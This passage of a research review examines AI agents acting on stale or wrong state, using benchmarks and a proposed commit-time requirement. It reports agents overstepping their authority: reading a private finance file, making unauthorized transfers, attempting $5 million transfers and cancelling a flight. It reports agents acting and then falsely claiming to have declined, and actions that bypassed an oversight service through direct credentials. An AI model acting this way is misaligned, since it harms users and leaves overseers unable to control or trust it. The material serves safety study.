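The results also depend on how large a loss someone assigns to a harmful action. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the size of this loss, keeping the memories and actions the same. The gate checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It approved no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, but it did so 64.2% of the time in the medium-loss cases because it calculated that the risk was acceptable. If a company assigned a medium loss to its customers' records, the gate would protect them only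 at that level.

### The gap between check and act

Even a perfect check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, which read something in one step and assume in the next that it is still true. If a confirmed premise has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing before the agent acts, and the other numbers from the example above stay the same, even a perfect check is no longer worthwhile once the possible harm exceeds about 940, and the agent should decline.

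Language models widen the gap between checking and acting because they take time to choose an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that use a web browser, where the page can change while the model is choosing what to click, so that the click lands on the changed page. The browser handles the agent's clicks and keystrokes like any others, and gives it no way to check the page and click in one indivisible step. Checking again immediately before the click shortens the gap but does not eliminate it, and an attacker who controls the page can try to time a change to fall within it.

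Locking the data during each tool call doesn't help much either. *Atomix* (2026) points out that these locks don't cover the time between reading, planning and writing, so two agents working on the same booking can overwrite each other's changes. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) draws on older work on such race conditions to require that a successful check stay protected until the agent has used its result.

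Databases can already do this with a conditional write, which goes through only if a stated condition holds at that moment. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several conditions on a real PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file, granting a role and promoting a data snapshot. They made another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a snapshot failing validation, and others were harmless, such as an update to its audit record.

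| Protection | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Write only if this record has not changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the premises still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

(A run counts as a safe completion if the final state is right, even if the other program had already done the work.)

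Checking first did not help here, because the change always came between the check and the write. When changes came at random times instead, a check immediately before the write left at most 0.2% of writes unsafe. Up to 66.0% of unprotected writes were unsafe when 16 other programs were making changes and 0.3 seconds passed between the agent's read and its write. Most of the danger therefore comes from the time the model spends thinking, and an ordinary check just before the write removes nearly all of it unless someone deliberately times the change.

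Testing whether a record has changed is safe but wasteful, since most changes do not affect whether the action is right. No unsafe writes got through when the software around the model kept track of the record's version number, but 4.9% of writes were unsafe when the model had to supply the number itself. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

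In the database task, a conditional write would be a new action, $\mathrm{wipeIf}(e)$, which empties the connected database only if that database is $e$. Assuming for simplicity that this is the only action involved, its effect on Empty is:

$$\mathrm{Empty}(d, do(\mathrm{wipeIf}(e), s)) \equiv \big(\mathrm{Target}(d,s) \wedge d = e\big) \vee \mathrm{Empty}(d,s)$$

Let $d$ be production and $e$ be staging. The first part is false because the two are different databases, which leaves:

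$$\mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}, do(\mathrm{wipeIf}(\mathrm{staging}), s)) \equiv \mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}, s)$$

Production stays unchanged wherever the connection leads and whatever the agent believes about it. The proof does not require a complete history, so it holds even if the agent is never told about the deployment. It does require a tool that checks the target and wipes the database as a single operation.

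The condition protects only the premises written into it. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. In one case, the agent deleted a file that another job had just begun to use. The file's record had not changed, because the database stored the reference to it in a different table. Even with a search of that table added, the condition still failed when the two operations overlapped. The deletion became safe only when the program that added references had to take the same lock as the program that deleted files.

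Software cannot always identify the facts behind an agent's action by tracking what the agent reads. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the agent's reads from its web requests, because a version number on the record being written does not cover the other records the agent relied on. But according to *CoAgent* (2026), that system could not detect 74% of the reads in the *S-Bus* study's coding tasks. An agent may also rely on something it read hours earlier and now has only in a summary.

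A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message about the block reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 26.6% of the time when the message included the current data, and 1.6% of the time when it also identified the premise that had failed and gave its current value.

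## Should accurate state tracking be a safety requirement?

Accurate state tracking should be a safety requirement for the facts on which a harmful action depends, but not for everything an agent believes. A company should set up permissions and backups first, because they limit the damage even when the agent is wrong. But an agent that has a fact wrong can still do harm within its permissions. A state-tracking requirement would also fail to prevent many failures, because agents often do the wrong thing even when they have the right information.

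### The case for a requirement

Wiping the connected database is correct only if it is the staging database and the user wants the old data gone. If either condition is false, the wipe does damage even if the agent means well. Training an agent to avoid harm doesn't solve this, because an agent that mistakes production for staging already intends no harm.

The argument for requiring accurate state tracking is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. After a reversible action, the agent can discover that it acted on a false assumption and repair the damage. If it deletes the only copy of a file or emails a secret to the wrong person, checking later can't undo the harm.

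### The case against, and the replies

Critics can answer that safety should not depend on the agent's beliefs. If the agent's credential gives access only to staging, an attempt to wipe production fails whatever the agent believes. At PocketOS, a narrower access token would have blocked the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have limited the loss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, follows this approach. It advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

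A second objection is that no agent could meet a requirement to be accurate about everything, because it can't recheck every fact before every step. Companies would either stop using agents for useful work or, more likely, ignore the requirement.

That objection works against a general demand for accuracy, but not against one limited to the premises of commit actions, since an action such as a wipe has only a handful of them. Somebody still has to identify those premises, and caution has drawbacks. AMV-Guard, for example, reduced harmful actions in AppWorld but also held up many safe ones.

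Permissions are a good defense, but they have to be broad enough for the task. An agent that refreshes staging needs permission to empty it, so permissions can't stop the agent from emptying it again after the new data is loaded. Permissions can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. The facts that need tracking therefore include whether an action is still permitted.

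To undo or finish an interrupted action, an agent also has to know whether the action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money. It let the service carry out a request and then cut off the confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when the confirmation arrived. When it was cut off, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

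Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. Keeping a local log of attempts only lowered this to 51.7%, because the log could not show whether the service had carried out the request. The main test used two small Llama models, but commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

Idempotency keys eliminated the duplicates in the three workflows whose services supported them, even though the agents tracked state no more accurately than before. This supports the critics. It suggests that a requirement should apply to the whole system, including the harness and the tools, and let developers choose how to meet it. The conditional wipe described earlier, for example, would satisfy such a requirement.

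Another weakness of backups is that restoring one changes the world but may not change the agent's memory to match. If engineers restore staging from a copy made before the refresh, an agent whose notes list the refresh as finished will leave the old data there. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore proposes restoring the agent's context and memory along with the data.

### Where errors enter long runs

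*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many failures better state records could address. The researchers traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each failure. Of these runs, 88 came from a public collection of question-answering tasks. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each transcript and classified the error.

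| How the error began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or tool argument | 25 | 26% |
| A misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| A faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| A defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| A fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

In the question-answering runs, the median error came 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it.

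Claude also judged which controls could have caught each error. Two of them amount to better state records. Rechecking beliefs against the environment could have caught the error in 41 runs, and recording the source of each stored fact could have caught it in 36. The paper does not report how many runs appear in both counts, so together the two controls could have caught between 43% and 81% of the failures.

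Each run also has one control marked as the most direct. In 37 runs (39%), it was one of these two. In the others, it was a different control, such as a fixed statement of the task's goals and limits (17 runs), a rule for when to stop (14) or an independent judge (11). The fixed statement preserves instructions such as "wait for my approval", so it could also count as part of the state record, which would raise the share to 57%.

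These figures are judgments about transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. No human checked Claude's classifications, although its choice of the first error fell within one step of a human label in 59% of the question-answering runs. The sample also includes little of the danger that a safety requirement is meant to address. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and only one error began in an external system. Information rarely becomes outdated when nothing else is changing, so the study probably understates the value of rechecking for agents that work alongside other people.

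The results also suggest that undo has limits. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

### Harm with the facts right

An agent can also do harm when it has every relevant fact right. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents went beyond what their users had authorized. Each task has a list of actions outside the user's authority. The sandbox doesn't block these actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. Four models ran the tasks in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort.

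Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, harness and effort. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%), and extra reasoning made no clear difference overall. In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure from the workspace, but it searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Ordinary file permissions would have prevented this, but more accurate state tracking would not have.

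The 19.2% is only an upper limit on how often the agents overstepped despite having the facts right. Some tasks give the agent outdated or missing information, such as an expired instruction that still seems to apply, or documentation that no longer matches how a tool behaves. Others don't distort the facts but include, for example, a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the approved route. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for these two kinds of task. Their runs also lasted at most 35 turns, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

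Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, since more careful agents may also be more likely to ask. In runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the first unauthorized action 68.4% of the time.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem of bad timing. It tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other contains a single reason not to proceed, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool. On average, agents handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but held back properly in only 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Stronger models have since come out, but the models that were good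 at tasks were not necessarily good at holding back, and some newer models in the test were worse at it than their predecessors.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then claimed to have declined. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result.

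Some of those agents may have read the warning without understanding what it implied, which would make the failure a persistence error or a missed consequence. Others clearly understood it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. This supports using spending limits, which work whether or not the agent understands the warning.

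### Guidance that goes beyond records

Government guidance already recommends more than record-keeping, although it is not law. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organizations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends testing agents before deployment for accurate execution, compliance with policies and correct use of tools.

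The Australian Signals Directorate's advice comes closer to a rule about state tracking. In one of its examples, an agent relies on stored permission decisions to use account-management functions, when each request should require a new check. If the same principle applied to an agent's other assumptions, the agent would have to check where the connection leads before every wipe.

Human approval doesn't replace such a check. If an agent has mistaken production for staging and asks for permission to "wipe staging", the user will probably agree, and the agent will then wipe production. To prevent this, the request would have to include the result of a recent check. IMDA also warns that people may trust automated systems too readily, and that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale.

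### Wording a requirement

A testable requirement could have four parts:

1. Before each commit action, the system identifies the action's premises, including the user's permission.
2. It confirms each premise from a current source, within a time limit that reflects how fast the fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do.
3. It logs the premises, the evidence for them and the outcome of the action.
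4. If it can't confirm a premise, it doesn't act, and it tells the user why.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, points out that sending private data outside an organization can't be undone, even if the tool is only meant to read. A web search that includes a customer's medical details should therefore count as a commit action. Salas proposes a service that stands between agents and the outside world and checks each proposed action against the current facts, policies and permissions it depends on. Changes to anything else don't block the action. The service also checks that the agent used the current versions of its model and tools.

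How fresh a fact must be depends on its rate of change. Suppose it changes at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour, and the highest acceptable chance that it has changed since the last check is $p$. The longest acceptable gap between the check and the action is then:

$$w = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{p}{\lambda}$$

If deployments move the agent's connection once every 50 hours on average, $\lambda$ is 0.02 per hour. For a routine action with an acceptable risk of 1%, a check is good for about 30 minutes. For a wipe with an acceptable risk of 0.01%, it is good for 18 seconds, and a model can easily take longer than that to choose its next action. For the most dangerous actions, the requirement should therefore be that the tool checks the premise and acts in one operation. The service Salas describes checks when it approves the action, so the remaining gap between check and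 action doesn't include the model's thinking time.

For each commit action, the log should record its arguments, its premises, and the source and time of the evidence for each premise. It should also record who gave permission, which attempts belong to the same operation, and the result, or "unknown" if no confirmation arrived. An investigator could then tell whether the agent acted on a false premise or made a bad choice, which was impossible in the case of the 48,218 deleted files.

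A service's log can still miss actions that bypass the service. In a small test on local servers, Salas compared the log with an independent journal of what had happened. All 18 actions that went through the service matched. The comparison also revealed eight actions that had bypassed the service by using credentials directly, but only after they had taken effect. The requirement should therefore prohibit giving agents any credentials that let them bypass the service.

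If the service can't check a premise, it should pause rather than rely on what the agent remembers. If it finds that a premise has changed, Salas would have the service reject the proposal and make the agent start again from the current state. Pausing can also do harm. If an agent wipes staging and only then finds that it can't verify the new data, staging stays empty. The agent should check the premises of the whole sequence before the first step it can't reverse, a rule that the agents that cancelled the flight also needed.

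The agent also has to report that it stopped. In *AgentAbstain*, agents held back without clearly saying so in 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined. They did no damage, but a user could have assumed the job was done.

### Measuring compliance

To measure compliance, an evaluator needs a simulated environment whose true state only the evaluator can see. The paired design of Liu and colleagues would work well. Every premise stays true in one version of each task, while in the other the evaluator silently makes one false after the agent has read it, for example by switching the connection from staging to production. The agent passes the pair if it completes the first version and never acts on the false premise in the second, where it may either stop and report the problem or switch the connection back to staging and continue.

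An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. If an agent ignores the evidence and acts with probability $q$, it passes a pair with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

The evaluator has to write the list of premises for each action, because a system that wrote its own could comply perfectly by listing none. The evaluator can then calculate the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, which Wang and colleagues call coverage. This would expose an agent that skips its checks but happens to be right. Coverage counts a worthless check the same as a good one, so the evaluator also has to report how often actions with false premises were carried out.

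Authority needs separate tests, because an agent could verify that a private finance file exists and is up to date without being authorized to read it. For each task, the evaluator could list the actions outside the user's authority, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The test must also be large enough to detect rare disasters. If an agent makes no unsafe commits in $n$ independent cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs, and a perfect score on that many cases would rule out only rates above about 1.1%. Showing that an agent wipes the wrong database less than once in 1,000 opportunities would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

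Running each case only once can also hide unreliable behavior. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration, agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but in all three runs for only 63.6% of cases.
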